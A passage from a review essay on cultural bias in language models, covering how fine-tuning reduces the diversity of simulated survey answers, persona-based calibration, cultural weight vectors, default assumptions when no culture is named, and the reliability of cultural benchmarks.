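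The uniform answer wasn't always the majority's. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". This made the models less accurate than they could have been, because by Zhang and colleagues' measure, an option that more than half of people choose always has the highest average similarity to people's answers. That counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that "do not trust very much" is a safe compromise because it is close to many people's answers.

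Zhang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, citing a drop in Qwen 2.5's alignment with one group of Nigerians from 51.5 to 37.6. But the full training improved alignment with the least well-matched Nigerian groups in three of the six models. Alignment with these groups fell in all six models only when the training left out the United States and Australia.

### How much of the loss comes from training

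Zhang and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, using the same personas and questions, and diversity fell every time. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the fall. But they didn't train any models on unrelated multiple-choice questions for comparison, so the cultural content may not be what reduced diversity.

They also looked for a cause inside the models. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active before training remained among the most active afterwards. They suggest that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but say their analysis doesn't establish this as the cause.

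Another possible problem is that they always took a model's most probable answer. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 51% for every persona, this method would record a unanimous yes. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) checked for this problem with other models. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. For a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned on survey answers, sampling from the model's probabilities raised the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51.

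Ziaei also followed this model through its training. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
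| DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the spread in the answers disappeared during general instruction tuning, while accuracy barely improved. Survey tuning then made the answers more accurate but reduced the spread further. For Nigeria, the final ratio was 0.11.

Accuracy is a poor guide to spread, because giving each country's most common answer to every question would score 63.2%, higher than any of the models, with no spread. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded a smaller model according to how many people in the country gave the same answer. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21, as expected, because this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

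Still, survey tuning brought the large model's overall distribution of answers closer to people's, because the improvement in the average answer outweighed the loss of spread.

Preference tuning can also shrink the differences between countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs, then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The models' error on a separate measure of national values fell by 16% to 28%. But the five models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training data still contained clear national differences, so the loss must have come largely from the training method.

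People in India, Brazil and Japan chose the tuned model's answers over the original's about two thirds of the time. But they were judging which answer was more typical of their country's values, so they could have chosen a stereotyped answer.

### When countries look too different

Prompts can also exaggerate the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four models simulate 300 people per country. They measured the distance between each country's distribution of answers and the average distribution across countries, then divided it by the same distance for real people.

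The differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size when the prompt gave only the country, and 14% to 59% with detailed personas. A standard measure of similarity to people's answers didn't reveal that the differences had shrunk, because the detailed personas scored best on it in seven of eight comparisons. The personas probably caused part of the shrinkage, since Chae and colleagues drew their traits from the same list for every country.

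The exaggeration can coexist with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models make named societies too similar, because the two studies used different measures. Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers and ignored the order of the options. If every simulated German chose 2 and every simulated Indian chose 3, their measure would show no overlap between the countries. Eriksson and colleagues compared averages, which would differ by only one point. Uniform answers within each country can therefore exaggerate the differences between countries on the first measure and understate them on the second.

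### Applying only part of the adaptation

If full fine-tuning exaggerates a culture, a developer could apply a weaker version of the fine-tuning. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates images rather than text. An image model may exaggerate a culture by, for example, adding an unrequested mosque to a picture of a handshake in Iran.

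For each of 16 countries, they fine-tuned the model on 100 images from stronger image models. They then subtracted the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights θ_ft to get a cultural vector τ, and added it back at a chosen strength α:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0 \qquad\qquad \hat{\theta} = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau$$

This vector changes the model's weights, whereas a steering vector changes its activations. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, applying the vector at a strength of 0.7 sets that weight to 0.57.

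GPT-4o rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the country, how exaggerated its cultural elements were, and how many elements were wrong. For exaggeration, 1 meant balanced and 5 meant strongly stereotypical, misleading or irrelevant. The overall score is the average of the three ratings, with the last two reversed so that higher is better.

| Strength | Fit | Exaggeration | Wrong elements | Overall |
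|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 3.44 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 1.84 | 1.31 | 4.39 |
| 0.7 | 4.56 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| 1 (full fine-tuning) | 4.49 | 2.39 | 1.26 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 4.61 | 4.00 | 1.59 |

A strength of 0.7 scored better overall than full fine-tuning in 13 of the 16 countries, tied in Brazil and India, and scored slightly worse in Nigeria. The likely reason is that the training images themselves contained exaggerations. By 0.7, the model had learned what it needed to fit the country, and the rest of the change mainly added exaggeration.

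The benefit was smaller for activities that weren't in the training images, where exaggeration was 2.44 with the vector, 2.78 with full fine-tuning and 2.35 with the original model. People compared some of the images, but not those made with the vector at a strength of 0.7 against those from full fine-tuning, so this result depends on GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o also rated each image separately, so a set of images that all showed the same scene would score well if none were exaggerated.

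A developer could scale a language model's LoRA adapter in the same way, but the image results don't show whether this would preserve a range of opinions. Ziaei tried a cruder mixture, sending 5% of the questions to a smaller model without survey tuning. This raised the spread of answers from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Nigeria's spread rose from 0.13 to only 0.36.

### Personas based on real respondents

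Researchers can give a model the values of many real Ghanaians instead of asking it to imagine a typical one. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) showed why this might help. They sampled 2,000 sets of answers from Gemma 4 31B for each prompt and placed them on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The answers clustered far more tightly than people's, and many fell on the same point.

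Their method has four steps:

1. They sample real survey respondents from a country.
2. A language model turns each person's answers to the ten questions behind the map into short descriptions beginning with "You".
3. The model under test answers a new question as that person, and the researchers record the probability of every option.
4. They average these probabilities over all the personas.

Descriptions of individuals have to keep the model from assuming too much from one trait. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality may not be conservative about everything else. Models made more accurate predictions when the descriptions were written to prevent such assumptions, which suggests that models otherwise stereotype individuals as well as countries.

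Across 12 models and ten countries, these personas usually predicted average answers better than prompts with only the country or with demographic details. The gains were largest for countries that training data tends to underrepresent, such as Ghana. However, some test questions were similar to the questions used to build the personas. For example, a persona that includes someone's views on God makes it easier to predict how important religion is to them.

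The personas made the answers more varied, but still much less varied than people's. Raising the temperature *T*, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the options, would add variety but also shift the average answer. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction that keeps the average the same:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_k r_k q_k = \sum_k r_k p_k$$

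Here *p*ₖ is the original probability of option *k*, *q*ₖ is the new one, and *r*ₖ is the option's number on the scale. The software finds the value of β that keeps the average fixed. The example below uses invented probabilities and a temperature of 2.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% | 2.98 |
| Temperature only | 6% | 19% | 56% | 19% | 2.88 |
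| With the correction | 4% | 16% | 57% | 23% | 2.98 |

They chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The spread of the calibrated answers was much closer to that of people's answers, and the predicted averages didn't change.

This works well for estimating how much a population disagrees, but it gives the model no new information about who holds which view. More detailed personas could help, but missing detail is only part of the problem. Ziaei's personas also described people's values, and Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor using them would keep about 31% of the spread in human answers. The survey-tuned model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

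The method also needs survey data and a separate model call for each persona, although most of the improvement came from the first few personas. It suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a chatbot that has to give a user one answer.

### Local facts and contested values

Supporters of adaptation could reply that correct answers are worth some loss of variety. They are right about facts, since everyone who asks for Spain's emergency number should get 112. Uniform answers also do little harm when nearly everybody agrees. All of Ziaei's models matched about 88% to 90% of people on how important family is, despite keeping less than a quarter of the spread.

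The reply doesn't hold for questions on which people within a culture disagree. There is no correct Nigerian answer to whether divorce is justifiable, and a higher accuracy score means only that the model agrees with more Nigerians. Most questions in Zhang and colleagues' study were of this kind, covering trust, politics and religion, so their alignment gains don't show that the model got more facts right and can't justify the loss of diversity on that basis.

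| Question | Local answers | What a good test would check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number in Spain? | One is correct | Accuracy |
| What do Koreans drink with dessert? | Several are correct | Accuracy, and whether repeated answers go beyond the best-known drink |
| Is divorce justifiable? | People disagree | Whether the answer reflects the range of views and their sizes |

Developers can ask people from several regions of a country the same questions and sort the questions by whether the answers agree. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes is no substitute, because prompts against social bias also tended to reduce cultural accuracy in Yamamoto and colleagues' Japanese tests.

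On some contested questions, the right behaviour depends on the task. When asked to predict whether people think it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, both GPT-4o and Ziaei's survey-tuned model answered "never" for every respondent in every country. In Kenya, respondents' actual average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A chatbot that gives advice should say that such violence is wrong, wherever the user lives. But a charity planning a campaign in Kenya would need to know how many people disagree, and the models' predictions would wrongly suggest that nobody does.

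Asking a model directly for the range of opinion may help. Ziaei had GPT-4o state how answers would be distributed and then sampled from that distribution, and the answers to this question varied again. Accuracy fell by 12 points, but some loss is unavoidable on a test that counts individual matches when a model stops giving everyone the most common answer.

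## What should a model assume when no culture is named?

Any attempt to change a model's default requires deciding what the model should assume when a user names no culture. Lee and colleagues aimed for an even split between local and Western items, and *DiSCo* defines zero bias as an equal share for each of its 12 cultures. Veselovsky and colleagues' universal steering vector pushes a model towards the culture of the user's language, while preference tuning leaves the decision to whoever judges the answers. Leaving a model unchanged is also a choice, because it keeps whatever default training produced.

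One question in Mor-Lan and colleagues' LocQA asks in Spanish for the emergency number, and it shows how much these targets differ. The answer 911 is right for Mexico and the United States, but Spain uses 112, and LocQA covers 17 other Spanish-speaking countries.

### Defaults that give one answer

If a model represents every culture equally often, a small country doesn't lose out just because few of its people write online. Equal shares make sense when variety is useful, as with the names in a series of stories. If people asked for an emergency number, though, the model would pick a country at random, and most of them would get the wrong number. The result also depends on how the world is divided into cultures. The cultures in *DiSCo* include both Indonesia and West Java, a province of Indonesia, so equal shares would favour Indonesians.

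Balance between local and Western items is easier to measure, since it needs only two lists, and it doesn't require assuming that everyone who writes in Korean wants Korean food. But a model could split its suggestions evenly between Korea and the West and never mention India. In Spanish, it isn't clear which items are local, because Spain is a Western country and Mexico has the same emergency number as the United States.

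Inferring the culture from the language of the question fits the way people talk. As Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, speakers usually leave out what seems obvious to them, and someone who asks for the emergency number in Japanese almost certainly means Japan's. But Spanish only narrows the question to about 20 countries, and French is an official language in 29. The rule also fails for people who write in a second language.

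The argument for following population is that every person counts equally. Suppose 100 people ask the question in Spanish. Sixty need 911, and the other 40 are split evenly among four other numbers. The table shows how many would get the number they need.

| How the model chooses | People who get the right number |
|---|---|
| Always the most common number | 60 |
| Each number as often as people need it | 40 |
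| All five numbers equally often | 20 |

As with survey answers, always giving the most common answer matches the most people, but the same 40 people get the wrong number every time.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call models "demographic probability engines" because they favour larger countries, but current defaults are far from proportional. In LocQA, a country with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher, while proportional shares would differ by a factor of ten. The scoring understates the difference somewhat, because an answer such as 911 counts for every country that uses it.

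### Several answers, or a question back

A model could instead list several numbers, each with its country. Tan and colleagues' debating agents did something similar for food, adding mansaf (a Jordanian lamb dish) and ugali (an East African maize porridge) to an answer that might otherwise have mentioned only roast chicken or hotpot. Naming the country also shows users what the model has assumed. Someone in Madrid would know to keep looking after reading "911 in Mexico", but might not after reading only "911".

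Deciding which countries to include is difficult, because 20 numbers are too many to read in an emergency and a shorter list needs a rule for leaving countries out. Models already tend to add the American answer to their lists, so it can still appear first or second. A vaguer reply, such as "call your local emergency number", favours no country but is no use to someone who doesn't know the number.

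Asking "Which country are you in?" is the only option that obtains the missing information, but it delays the answer, and users would soon find it annoying before every recipe or bedtime story. Existing benchmarks also give developers little reason to try it. *DiSCo* accepts only a letter as an answer, and LocQA records a single reply to each question, so a model that only asked for the country would not be marked correct.

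When a user asks for the emergency number, the best reply is probably a few likely numbers labelled by country, followed by a question about where the user is. If the user's location is already available, the model can give only the local number. For a bedtime story, where a wrong guess does little harm, it can choose a setting and vary it from one story to the next.

### Ten legitimate answers to a dilemma

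The case for showing several answers is stronger for questions about values, because there is no correct number to find. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested 17 models on 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life. A family might divide responsibilities by age, by ability or equally between men and women, for example, and each arrangement is normal somewhere.

An OpenAI reasoning model wrote ten one-sentence answers to each dilemma. Each answer reflected the values of one group of countries in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, but didn't name the culture. Reviewers checked that the answers would seem reasonable in those countries. The models being tested then had to choose one answer and explain why. The table shows the four groups whose answers they chose most often and the two whose answers they chose least.

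| Group of countries | Average share of choices (10% = no preference) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer also came first in all seven subject areas. GPT-4o's default survey answers were closest to Finland's, so two different kinds of test suggest that models' default values are more Nordic than American.

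However, nobody gave the dilemmas to people. Readers around the world might also prefer the Nordic answers, either because they sound conciliatory or because the model that wrote all the answers wrote the Nordic ones better. The 10% baseline assumes that each culture's answers should be chosen equally often, and the test can't show that this is the right target.

Rahman and Salam recommend that models show several options, explain the trade-offs and label the values behind each, so users can decide what fits their local norms. For a question about a family dispute, a model could offer one answer that puts respect for elders first and another that puts equal treatment first. Labelling the value instead of the nationality also avoids suggesting that everyone in a country agrees.

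Their test required a single choice, so it doesn't show how well models would do this. The models' explanations give some reason for doubt. Although 87.9% mentioned at least two of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions, only about 5% to 6% mentioned assertiveness or gender equality. A model that rarely mentions gender equality might not label it when it is the main difference between two options.

### Language as a stand-in for culture

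CCD-Bench is in English, so it can't show whether models express different values in other languages. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) studied this in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English, with three OpenAI models and three versions of Google's Gemma. They asked each model to write replies to an imaginary survey of random people on a topic, then compared the share of supportive replies with real survey results.

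In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion. Three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

Greater skill in a language didn't reliably bring a model closer to local opinion. Gemma models with higher scores on language tests matched local opinion better in all four languages, but for the OpenAI models this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and three per company is too few to establish a trend.

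These results show that a model can write good Dutch without reflecting Dutch opinion. Language can still be a good clue to where a user lives, since most people who write in Danish live in Denmark. A developer could reasonably treat Danish as a sign of Denmark, but would have to train or instruct the model to do so. Spanish and English are weak clues to where a user lives.

### Can a test show that a default has improved?

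Suppose a developer changes a model's reply to the Spanish question from "911" to "911 in Mexico, 112 in Spain". LocQA's measure of American bias would stay the same, because both replies contain the American number, but Spain's regional score would rise. *DiSCo* couldn't record the new reply. Whether the default has improved depends on which target the test uses.

Even with an agreed target, small changes to a test can alter the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the models write out the answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

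Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of forced choice by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

CCD-Bench, *DiSCo* and the Cultural Bias Score offer no neutral option either, so they may measure preferences that a model wouldn't express if it could decline to choose. But models can't always stay neutral. A character in a story needs a name, and a forced choice is a reasonable way to test which names a model prefers.

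The order of the options matters too. In CCD-Bench, models chose the Eastern European answer more than twice as often when it came first as when it came eighth. Rahman and Salam rotated the options, so the order effect was about equal for all ten groups of countries. In a test with a fixed order, it could favor some groups over others.

A model can also score well by giving nearly the same answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such answers will be close to those of any country with average values, even if the model has no information about that country.

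Inconsistent answers cause a further problem. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because random variation in two sets of answers lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{c_m c_p}$$

Here *c*ₘ is the correlation between the model's answers on two attempts, and *c*ₚ is the same figure for samples of people. If they are 0.25 and 0.81, even a model whose underlying views matched people's perfectly would score only 0.45. A change that only made the model more consistent could therefore look like an improvement in its cultural values.

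### The case for survey and multiple-choice tests

Defenders of these tests can reply that human surveys have order effects too, and that researchers handle them by rotating the options and averaging the results. Surveys also provide representative answers from many countries, which would be very expensive to collect again for every model. And a developer checking whether a method worked doesn't need an exact score, as long as the comparison before and after is fair. Khan and colleagues themselves say their results don't make such tests "fundamentally invalid".

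*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the reply some support. It tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each scenario has two legitimate options. A model's score on one axis is the share of its choices that are secular rather than religious, and its score on the other is the share that favour personal freedom over obedience.

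The scores depended heavily on the model's role. Across both axes, models chose the secular or freer option 79.7% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57.3% when acting as an agent. The ranking of the models was more stable. Didenko and colleagues measured this with Kendall's *W*, which in its basic form, without ties, is

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of conditions, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. *W* is 1 when every condition gives the same ranking, and it averages 1/*m* when rankings are random. Across the four roles, *W* was 0.74 for personal freedom and 0.51 for secular values, compared with 0.25 by chance. For 11 models tested in both English and Russian, *W* was 0.91 on the two axes combined, compared with 0.5 by chance.

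This is good evidence that such tests can separate models with very different scores, but weaker evidence that they can compare a model before and after a small change, because models in the middle of the ranking moved a lot. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on personal freedom when its role changed.

Didenko and colleagues also used only one prompt wording and one option order in their main test. The secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would score high in every role, so the rankings would look stable whatever its values were. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the researchers kept no record of its size or which models it covered.

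Rotating the options doesn't solve every problem. Didenko and colleagues cite Meyer and colleagues' study of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. Reversing the answer scale didn't remove this pattern.

### What a sound evaluation would include

Evaluators should state which default they count as better, and why, before anyone sees the results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering plans in advance, as social scientists often do, so that researchers can't choose the format that makes their method look best. A test with fixed options should vary their order and wording and include a neutral choice.

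The main test should use open-ended answers, so that a model can give a list, ask a question or state its assumption. Mor-Lan and colleagues used this format for facts, with a judge model that agreed with people on 92% of the 80 judgments they checked. Answers about manners and values need human judges from the culture concerned. When Tan and colleagues used AI judges, the share of unbiased answers from their debate method was 57.6% or 86%, depending on how they combined the judgments.

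Tests should include some cultures that were absent from training. Lee and colleagues tested their adapters on new sentences and items, but always from cultures that the adapters had been trained on. If their shared adapter also worked for Ethiopia, which was not in its training data, that would suggest it had learned to use cultural context in general.

Researchers should also report results for each culture, because the average can improve while results for some cultures get worse, as Finland's did when a prompt named it. In the emergency number example, they would ask people in Honduras and Bolivia, as well as in Mexico and Spain, whether the reply gave them a number they could call.
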